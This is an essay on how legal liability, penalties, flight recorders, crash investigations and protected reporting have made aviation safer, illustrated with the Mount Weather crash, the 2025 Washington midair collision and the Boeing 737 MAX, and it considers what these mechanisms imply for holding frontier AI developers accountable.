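# How liability, accountability and feedback shape safety in high-stakes engineering and in AI

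## How recording, reporting, liability and penalties act on a firm

Commercial flying, nuclear power and several other dangerous industries are much safer than they were in their early decades. Better machines account for part of the gain, and people commonly credit the rest to four mechanisms: instruments that record what happened, systems that turn failures into lessons, legal liability for harm, and penalties for those responsible. Governments and courts are now deciding how far the same mechanisms should apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observed in *Catastrophic Liability* that the companies themselves, or outside evaluators contracted to test the finished product, were largely responsible for verifying that these models were safe.

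### Knowing what failed, and having a reason to fix it

Recording instruments, such as the flight recorder in an airliner, capture how a system behaved, so that investigators do not have to rely on memory or on the word of whoever was in charge. Incident feedback puts such records to use. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or departed from safe operation, though the exact definition varies between laws and databases. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In a feedback loop, someone records the event, investigates it, explains it, changes a design or a procedure, and then checks that the change worked. The loop can break at any of those steps, for example if a firm keeps excellent logs but nobody reads them.

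Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to others, and victims enforce it by suing. An authority or an employer imposes penalties, such as a fine, a suspended permit, a prison sentence or a dismissal. A regulator can fine a company for a violation that hurt nobody, whereas a lawsuit over an accident requires a victim.

Instruments and feedback help a firm learn what fails, while liability and penalties give it a motive to fix the fault. A firm that understands a fault may still decide that the repair costs too much, and a firm under legal pressure but with poor information may spend heavily on the wrong part. Lawsuits also provide some knowledge. The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell (2008) pointed out in *Liability for Accidents* that victims are sometimes better placed than the state to see how a harm came about, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to come forward.

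### Negligence, strict liability and damages

Courts apply two main rules in deciding whether the party that caused an accident must pay for it. Under negligence, the party must pay only if it is proved to have taken less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm it caused, without proof of carelessness. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell noted that negligence is the dominant rule and that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

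The classic test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge that sank in New York harbor. In January 1944, two men working from a tug adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left the previous afternoon. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand held that an attendant should have been aboard during daylight working hours in such a busy harbor, and the barge's owner had to bear a third of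 the loss from the sinking.

Pandya (2025) explains to law students in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* that, in practice, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take some precaution. The fact that competitors omitted it too is no defense. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

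A defendant who loses pays compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages beyond that loss to punish or deter. Shavell's main argument for punitive damages, which is narrower than the popular one, is that they make up for the times when wrongdoers escape liability. If victims win payment only one time in four, total damages of four times the harm make the expected payment equal to the harm. By this reasoning, a firm should pay extra for dumping toxic waste at night, when it might escape detection, but not for damage it does in plain view.

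American law limits how large a multiple of compensatory damages a punitive award can be. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a $145 million punitive award against the insurer State Farm was excessive when compensatory damages were $1 million. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a critical commentary on the ruling, quotes the court's preference for single-digit multiples and objects that the sum needed to deter has no systematic relation to the victim's loss. Deterring a firm that pays for only one in twenty of its harms would take a multiple well above that range.

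### What a safety check is worth to the firm

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, used invented numbers to illustrate how much care is worth taking. Suppose an accident would cause a loss of 100. With no precautions, its probability is 15 percent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the probability only to 8 percent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent a few more accidents.

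Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* then has probability *p*(*x*). The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that owes nothing for accidents minimizes *x* alone, so it takes no care. If it has to pay *h* whenever an accident happens, it minimizes the full sum, and spends on safety until the next dollar would save less than a dollar of expected payment.

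Suppose a $40,000 safety check would cut a firm's chance of a $500 million accident from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected harm would fall from $100,000 to $50,000, so the check is worth doing, and a strictly liable firm that could pay the whole $500 million would do it. But if the firm has only $300 million to lose, the check lowers its expected payment from $60,000 to $30,000. That $30,000 saving is less than the cost of the check, so the firm skips it. The other $20,000 of benefit would have gone to victims whom the firm could not have paid in full.

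Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a firm too little. Even a large firm can be judgment-proof if the potential accident is large enough.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. A careful firm owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. The check costs less than the harm it prevents, so a court that has the facts and applies a Hand-style test will treat skipping it as negligent. The $300 million firm will therefore do the check, because it costs $40,000 and skipping it would mean an expected payment of $60,000.

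| Rule and firm's assets | Expected cost without the check | Expected cost with the check | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $500 million | $100,000 | $90,000 | Does the check |
| Strict liability, $300 million | $60,000 | $70,000 | Skips it |
| Negligence, $300 million | $60,000 | $40,000 | Does the check |
| Negligence, $150 million | $30,000 | $40,000 | Skips it |

With these figures strict liability stops working below $400 million in assets, and negligence below $200 million.

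That is a point in favor of negligence, but negligence is harder for courts to apply. A court has to work out what the right precaution was and whether the firm took it, while under strict liability it needs only to measure the harm. If firms cannot predict where a court will draw the line, they may overspend on precautions to be sure of meeting the standard. Courts also leave out of the standard whatever they cannot readily judge, and Shavell gives research and development as an example. Weil (2024) argues similarly in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence would push AI developers to adopt well-established safety practices, but only strict liability would reward them for finding new ones.

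Negligence liability also gives a careful firm no reason to cut back on a dangerous activity. Suppose the figures above describe a single run of a plant, and the run earns $70,000 before safety costs. The check costs $40,000 and leaves $50,000 of expected harm, so the full cost of $90,000 exceeds the earnings and the run should not go ahead. Under negligence the firm pays only for the check, so it makes $30,000 and runs the plant.

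Insurance also changes a firm's incentive to take care. An insured firm is prone to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the losses, unless the insurer can observe its precautions and price the policy accordingly. Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance. If the $300 million firm bought a $500 million policy, two-fifths of the premium would cover harm it would not otherwise have had to pay for. A government can make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's analysis, this restores the motive to take care if insurers can observe a firm's precautions, but may weaken it further if they cannot.

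### Paying afterwards or obeying rules beforehand

Liability influences firms because they expect to pay if they cause harm. Safety regulation sets rules beforehand, such as a design standard or a compulsory inspection. As Shavell (2012) stressed, officials ordinarily check compliance with these rules whether or not any harm has occurred.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. The first is who knows more about the risk. A firm usually understands its own plant better than an official does, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. A regulator who cannot tell how risky each firm is has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. But sometimes the regulator knows of a danger that firms underestimate, and a rule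 can correct their mistake.

The next two considerations are whether the firm could pay for the harm and whether anyone would sue it. The $300 million firm illustrates the first. The second matters even if the firm has its full $500 million. If victims sue only half the time, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, the check saves the firm only $25,000 under strict liability, so the firm skips it, as the poorer firm did. An inspector who insists on the check avoids both problems.

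The last consideration is administrative cost. Liability creates legal costs only after someone is harmed, whereas regulation requires paying inspectors even in years when no one is. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cited estimates that legal and related costs at least equal the amount victims receive.

Shavell thought existing law was broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and putting serious hazards to health or the environment under direct rules. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that using both methods together is often best. Regulation sets a minimum standard for everyone, lower than it would be if regulation were used alone, and liability induces the more dangerous firms to exceed it. The advantage disappears if firms have so little to lose, or so small a chance of being sued, that liability induces none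 of them to do more than the minimum.

For AI, these considerations conflict. Weil puts great weight on knowledge, arguing that agencies are in a worse position to understand frontier models than the laboratories that train them. Ability to pay points toward regulation, since damage from the worst accidents feared from AI would exceed any developer's assets. But rules do not guarantee that anyone examines the danger closely. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

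### Blame and candor

In the model of care, a firm is a single decision-maker that knows what goes on inside it. In a real firm, that knowledge starts with individuals such as pilots, control-room operators and engineers, and it is often about their own mistakes. Reporting a mistake lets everyone else learn from it, but it also provides evidence for a dismissal, a fine or a lawsuit. Heavier blame therefore gives people more reason both to take care and to hide the mistakes they still make.

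Firms face the same temptation to hide risks instead of reducing them. In Shavell's model, a firm's expected payment is the probability of an accident, times the probability of a suit, times the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. A firm can lower this amount by operating more safely, which makes an accident less likely, or by keeping thin records and writing vague memos, which make a successful suit less likely and may cost less. Higher damages for concealment help only if somebody eventually discovers it. Near misses are especially easy to conceal because no victim asks questions, and firms have a reason to conceal them because a frank written account could later help a plaintiff prove that the firm knew of a precaution and did not take it.

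Protected reporting is the usual compromise between punishing mistakes and learning about them. People who report their own mistakes or hazards get confidentiality or limited immunity from punishment, as airline pilots do for many unintentional errors. Some carelessness therefore goes unpunished. Recording instruments ease the conflict a little because they work whether or not anyone confesses, though the firm often controls them. For AI, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favored a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release, together with legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection mostly helps employees who expose what their company has done, and does less for engineers who report their own errors. How much a given amount of blame suppresses reporting is an empirical question that liability theory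 does little to answer.

### Stated intentions

Relying on a firm's stated intentions means trusting promises that no outsider checks and that the firm can break without penalty. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company will test for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Such a framework is only a stated intention if the company alone judges whether it complied and nothing happens when it did not.

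In the simple model of care, a promise of this kind changes nothing, because the firm still owes nothing for accidents. In practice it can have some effect, because companies have reputations to protect and employees who may mean what they say. Customers can also press firms to take care. Shavell showed that if buyers can observe how risky each firm's product is, they will pay less for the dangerous ones, and liability is unnecessary. If buyers know only the average risk, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care and loses the motive to take it. People hurt by a product they never bought cannot press the firm in this way, because they are not its customers.

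People outside a company can also help hold it to its promises. Under the approach Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify", companies publish information about their systems and independent parties check the safety claims. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States, because a court deciding what was reasonable can look to documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If so, a developer that ignores a voluntary standard risks losing a negligence suit. But that risk matters only if a victim can find out what the developer failed to do and the developer has enough money to pay.

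## Airline flying: flight recorders, crash investigation and protected reports

Airlines and their regulators have built one of the most complete feedback loops in any dangerous industry. Airliners record their flights in detail, an independent agency investigates crashes, and pilots can report most mistakes without losing their licenses. The system developed gradually, in response to crashes, and an accident in 1974 shows how its parts work together.

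### From a Virginia ridge to a new rule

On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was descending toward Dulles airport, outside Washington, through cloud and strong winds. When it was about 44 miles out, a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew took this as permission to go down to 1,800 feet, which was safe only nearer the airport, but the controller expected them to stay higher until they were closer. The airplane flew into a ridge called Mount Weather, and all 92 people aboard died.

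The cockpit voice recorder had captured the crew's mistake. The captain noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, talked it over with the others, and decided that the clearance overrode the chart. The recording helped investigators see that pilots and controllers held different beliefs about what a clearance permitted. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and also employs the controllers, now requires pilots to keep their last assigned altitude until they reach a charted stretch with a lower minimum. The FAA also ordered airlines to fit a device that warns crews when they are getting close to the ground.

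US airliners flew into terrain much less often after that. But in 1995, an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its device gave a warning, and 159 people died. The FAA later required an improved version that warns sooner by comparing the airplane's position with a stored map of the terrain.

The industry could have learned the lesson of Mount Weather without any deaths. Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a reliable way to warn TWA's.

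### What the recorders capture

An airliner carries two recorders, built to survive impact and fire. The flight data recorder stores measurements of how the airplane moved and how the crew used the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech, radio traffic and background sounds such as alarms.

US regulators first required data recorders in 1958, on large airliners that flew at high altitude. Those early recorders scratched traces of altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time onto metal foil. A new American airliner today must record at least 88 kinds of measurement. David Warren, an Australian chemist who worked on the unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, did much to develop the voice recorder and built a prototype in the 1950s. Australia and the United States made voice recorders compulsory in the 1960s.

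Pilots disliked having a microphone over their heads at work, so American law lets investigators publish a transcript of a cockpit recording but not the sound. For years the standard voice recorder kept only the last two hours, recording over anything older. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the recorder in time and the recording of the emergency was lost. Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders that year.

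Most of the value of flight data now comes from flights on which nothing went wrong. Airlines download the measurements and run software that flags anything outside normal limits, such as too fast an approach or too steep a descent. One such flight may mean that a pilot flew poorly that day. If many crews come in too fast to the same runway, the procedure is more likely to be the cause, and the airline or the FAA can change it. Under a 2001 regulation, the FAA does not use this data to punish pilots or airlines, except for crimes and deliberate acts. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled data with the FAA through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program, which lets them look for hazards that no single airline would notice.

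### Investigation without the power to punish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation with a 1974 law. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It cannot fine an airline, suspend a pilot or write a regulation.

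Those powers belong to the FAA, and it makes sense to keep them separate from investigation. The FAA's own rules and controllers often play a part in accidents, as they did at Mount Weather, and an agency that investigated itself would be tempted to blame the pilots. Investigators also depend on help from the organizations they are examining. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions send technical experts to work alongside the NTSB, which does not admit their lawyers or insurers. These experts know the equipment best, although their employers have a stake in the findings.

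Federal law also keeps the board's report out of any lawsuit for damages. Plaintiffs may use the facts investigators gathered, such as measurements and transcripts, but not the board's analysis or its finding of cause. If that finding could decide a suit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, every participant would treat the investigation as the start of the trial and volunteer as little as possible. Also, unlike a court, the board looks for whatever would have to change to prevent a repetition, which may include things nobody had a legal duty to do. The drawback of the rule is that victims have to hire their own experts to prove again what the board may already have worked out.

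A recommendation becomes a requirement only if someone with authority adopts it. The Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them. If the FAA agrees with a recommendation, it usually has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and weigh costs against benefits, which can take years. Congress sometimes imposes a requirement itself. In 1987, it required airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, after an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, the year before, killing 82 people. TCAS detects nearby aircraft by their radio transponders and, if a collision looks likely, tells the pilots to climb or descend.

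### Why the reports go to NASA

After the crash at Mount Weather, the FAA invited pilots to report hazards and their own errors, and promised them limited immunity. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licenses. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which had aviation researchers and no power over licenses. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

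Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts read each one and may call the sender for details. They remove the names, return the identifying slip to the sender as proof of filing, and put selected reports in a public database. When a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else could fix it, but NASA cannot order anyone to fix it.

Suppose the FAA learns from radar that a pilot strayed from an assigned altitude. If the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but does not fine the pilot or suspend the license. This immunity does not cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified, and a pilot found in violation during the previous five years cannot claim it. It also binds only the FAA, so an employer that learns of the mistake in some other way can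 still act on it.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and recently about 100,000 a year. These totals are a poor measure of danger, because pilots have more reason to file when they suspect radar caught an error than when they narrowly avoided a hazard and nobody saw. The reports help explain what went wrong. Radar can show that an airplane left its altitude, but not that two similar-sounding call signs confused the crew. Airlines have since set up their own protected programs for pilots, and the FAA runs one for its controllers. Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards* describes a proposal by researchers at MIT and elsewhere to adopt similar limited immunity, and an independent investigator like the NTSB, for AI in health care.

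### How much safer flying became, and why

In 1929, the worst year on record, the United States had 51 fatal aviation accidents. Ouyang quotes an NTSB official as saying that the same rate would mean about 7,000 a year at today's volume of traffic. Flying has continued to get safer in recent decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in *Airline Safety* (2024) that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a risk about 39 times lower.

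The Commercial Aviation Safety Team takes credit for part of the American improvement. After several bad crashes in 1996, a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the team to achieve it. Its analysts study past crashes, estimate how many each possible remedy would have prevented, and rank the remedies. Members commit to the best ones, and the team tracks whether they follow through. It says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

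That is a before-and-after comparison, and crashes are so rare that one or two can change the rate a lot. No similar group of airlines went without the team's remedies, so nobody knows how far the risk would have fallen anyway.

The same problem affects any claim that protected reporting made flying safer, because many other changes helped too. Jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines. Radar and better navigation told crews and controllers where airplanes were. Pilots began to practice emergencies in simulators, and airlines trained junior crew members to challenge a captain's mistake. Regulators tightened the rules throughout. The accident rate of jet airliners had already dropped steeply in the 1960s, before NASA took its first report. Investigations share the credit for safer machinery because they often pushed it into service, as with the ground-warning device. I know of no way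 to divide the credit, and neither the long decline in accidents nor the size of NASA's database shows how much reporting contributed.

 

### The collision near Washington

Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than a few people. On the evening of January 29, 2025, a regional jet flown by PSA Airlines, an American Airlines subsidiary, was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south. The controller wanted more space between arrivals and asked the crew to circle to runway 33 instead of landing on the main runway. An Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight was following the Potomac south along Route 4, a published helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Even a helicopter that stayed at 200 feet and close to the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane descending to runway 33. The jet and the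 helicopter collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people aboard died.

*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), testimony to Congress by NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy, contains the board's full analysis. As at Mount Weather, the recorders showed what each side had failed to understand. The controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". Seventeen seconds before the collision he told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the crucial words. The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice said that he had the jet in sight and would stay clear of it. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, and the recording gave no sign that the crew saw the collision coming.

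The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. It did not order a climb, because its designers had suppressed such orders below 900 feet to avoid false alarms near airports. In the tower, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, at one point 12 aircraft, although enough staff were present to split the job.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its official statement of cause with the FAA rather than with any individual. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk.

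### What the data showed before the crash

Several sets of records contained evidence of the danger. The counts below come from Homendy and from *Plane Crash*, an account of the board's early findings by the radio station WFDD.

| Events near Reagan National | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 (about 390 a month) |
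| Of these, less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Airplane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Airplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

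The largest figure works out at one event for every 62 commercial flights in or out, but most of those passes were not near collisions. A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, and pilots who can see each other may legally fly much closer than that. What the figure shows is how heavily the airport relied on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. The 85 closest passes, about two a month, are harder to explain away. (That pilots also filed 85 reports is a coincidence.)

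NASA's database also contained a warning, a July 2015 report of a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to runway 33, the same maneuver that ended in the collision nearly ten years later.

### Who had to act on it

FAA software automatically flagged risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it produced 874 reports for the area around the airport, and the FAA's reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. No rule sets a minimum distance when pilots separate themselves by sight, so a very close pass could be legal. The reviewers did not normally look up the voluntary reports, in which pilots might have described how the encounter felt from the cockpit.

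Other organizations each had only part of the information. PSA had its pilots' reports but no access to the radar data. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off alarms in airliners, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures once it found out, which is limited evidence that the information would have been useful to those who could act on it. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know that they routinely flew above the route's maximum altitude.

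Local controllers understood the problem well. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why it was not adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying the term applied to movements on the ground. In 2023, staff at the regional radar center asked for fewer arrivals per hour. A manager there told investigators that the request never reached higher levels because it was "too political".

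Controllers had identified this specific route, beside this airport, more than a decade before the crash. Warnings are still easier to find once a crash has shown investigators where to look, and a case chosen because it ended in disaster cannot show how often the feedback loop works. In this case, the people collecting reports did much of their job, but nobody had to decide on the proposal by a set date and give reasons for refusing it. A written duty alone would not have been enough. An FAA order already required a yearly review of helicopter routes, and the agency could not produce documents showing that anyone had carried one out for Washington.

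The years without a collision may have made matters worse. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a traffic warning before he had seen the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. In November 2024, FAA auditors noticed that a controller had told the pilots of arriving airplanes that helicopter crews had them in sight before the crews had said so. Each uneventful flight made such shortcuts look safer than they were. The board called this "normalization of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

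### Fear, and the lack of it

The board's findings on safety culture complicate the usual case for protected reporting. Controllers at the airport said they were comfortable filing reports, and the FAA's program received 520 reports from or about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But investigators found fear higher up in the FAA. One FAA safety specialist would not speak to them until her retirement was final, and said she had been harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. At the board's hearing, officials had to seat managers away from their subordinates out of concern that the managers were influencing the subordinates' answers. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA crash* (2026) quotes Homendy as saying that retaliation occurred even after she had made everyone at the hearing promise not to retaliate.

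The Army had nearly the opposite problem. Its pilots felt free to raise concerns with their commanders, yet pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no formal hazard reports in the year before the accident. The board did not establish why, but it cited research in which pilots blamed the effort of filing, fear of consequences and doubt that anything would change. The brigade's safety staff also had little time for reports. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and the battalion's own safety officer spent about three-quarters of his time on ground safety and occupational health.

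### What changed afterwards

The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the collision. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous stretch of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings, or its opposite end for takeoffs. Three days later the FAA removed the stretch from its charts altogether, which the board recorded as more than it had asked for. Local staff had sought the change for years, and it came about six weeks after the collision killed 67 people.

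The rest has gone more slowly. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The recommendations include an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such events, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reported that controllers are no longer allowed to rely only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. But in September 2026 the board was still dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of its recommendations. The FAA (2026) says that it has used AI tools since February 2025 to look for similar hotspots elsewhere. In October, *New Army report reveals systemic failures leading to deadly DCA mid-air collision* (Bash, 2026) reported that the Army's inquiry had also found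 a series of systemic failures.

The hardest argument is over ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilot. The NTSB's simulation suggests that it would have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they got. The board had recommended 17 times since 2006 that ADS-B In be required, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). In November 2024, two months before the crash, the FAA told the board that it would not pursue further requirements of this kind.

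Cost is the main objection. Eno puts the equipment at $1,500 to $3,000 for an aircraft owner, while FedScoop reports that American Airlines spent about $50,000 per airliner. Eno also cites a study in which aircraft with ADS-B In had 89 percent fewer fatal accidents than those without it. This figure probably overstates the benefit, since owners who buy safety equipment may be more careful in other ways.

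In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the technology. The House then voted for it by 264 to 133 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Vows to Keep Fighting for Aviation Safety*), one vote short of the two-thirds needed under the fast-track procedure, after the military withdrew its support at the last minute. The House later passed its own broader bill, and by mid-September 2026 the two chambers had not agreed on a combined version.

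### The government admits liability

The lawsuits proceeded separately. In December 2025, before the NTSB had announced its findings, the Justice Department admitted in one of about two dozen suits that the government had breached its duty of care and caused the accident. According to CBS News' *U.S. government admits fault in midair collision* (2025), the government conceded that the helicopter's pilots had failed to see and avoid the jet and that a controller had negligently failed to follow the procedures for visual separation. American Airlines is also a defendant, and a judge has set a trial for April 2027, according to The Independent's *Trial date set for deadliest US air disaster in more than 20 years* (2025).

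These are errors by people on duty that night, whereas the NTSB put the placement of the route first. The difference partly reflects which claims a court can hear. The statute that allows negligence suits against the federal government excludes claims over discretionary policy decisions, which may include where to run a helicopter route. The statute also rules out punitive damages. Awards against the government generally come from a central Treasury fund, so the FAA office that left Route 4 in place would not have to pay them from its own budget.

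## The Boeing 737 MAX: when the consequences came late

Flight recorders, crash investigations and pilots' reports mostly reveal faults in airplanes that are already flying. Someone has to catch a fault in a new design earlier, when the FAA certifies the design as safe, but nobody caught the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX at that stage. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The FAA had certified the airplane two years before.

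### One sensor

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airplane first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and their position tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS brought the nose down without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

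The airplane carries two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

Pilots could stop this with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same failure in the same airplane, and a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told them what to do. They landed safely. The captain listed several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn that using them had saved the flight.

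The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It describes how MCAS became more dangerous late in development. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let the software move the stabilizer much further at low speeds, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

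Boeing relied on pilots as the backup if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. FAA guidance assumes that a crew will react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or any airline, though the rules did not require it to.

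A cockpit alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX airplanes because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing noticed the error in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and told its customers only after the first crash.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. They know the design well, but the company pays them and decides their careers. (AI developers that test their own models face a similar conflict, usually with no regulator behind them.)

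One of these employees asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could set off MCAS. After a test flight in 2016, another raised concerns about faulty readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted those concerns. The House committee found no sign that either warning reached the FAA. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff had agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's authorized representatives agreed to the plan.

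In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA was not a reliable check either. Its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor, and in a later survey, 49 percent of the FAA safety staff who responded doubted that anyone would address safety concerns.

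The committee accepted that not all of these omissions broke a rule. After the first crash, Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS and listed several analyses it had skipped or never updated. It concluded that there had been no violation, and the FAA agreed. Like the close passes near Reagan National, an omission could create a serious danger without breaking a rule.

### What extra training would have cost

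In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets the next summer. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new airplane.

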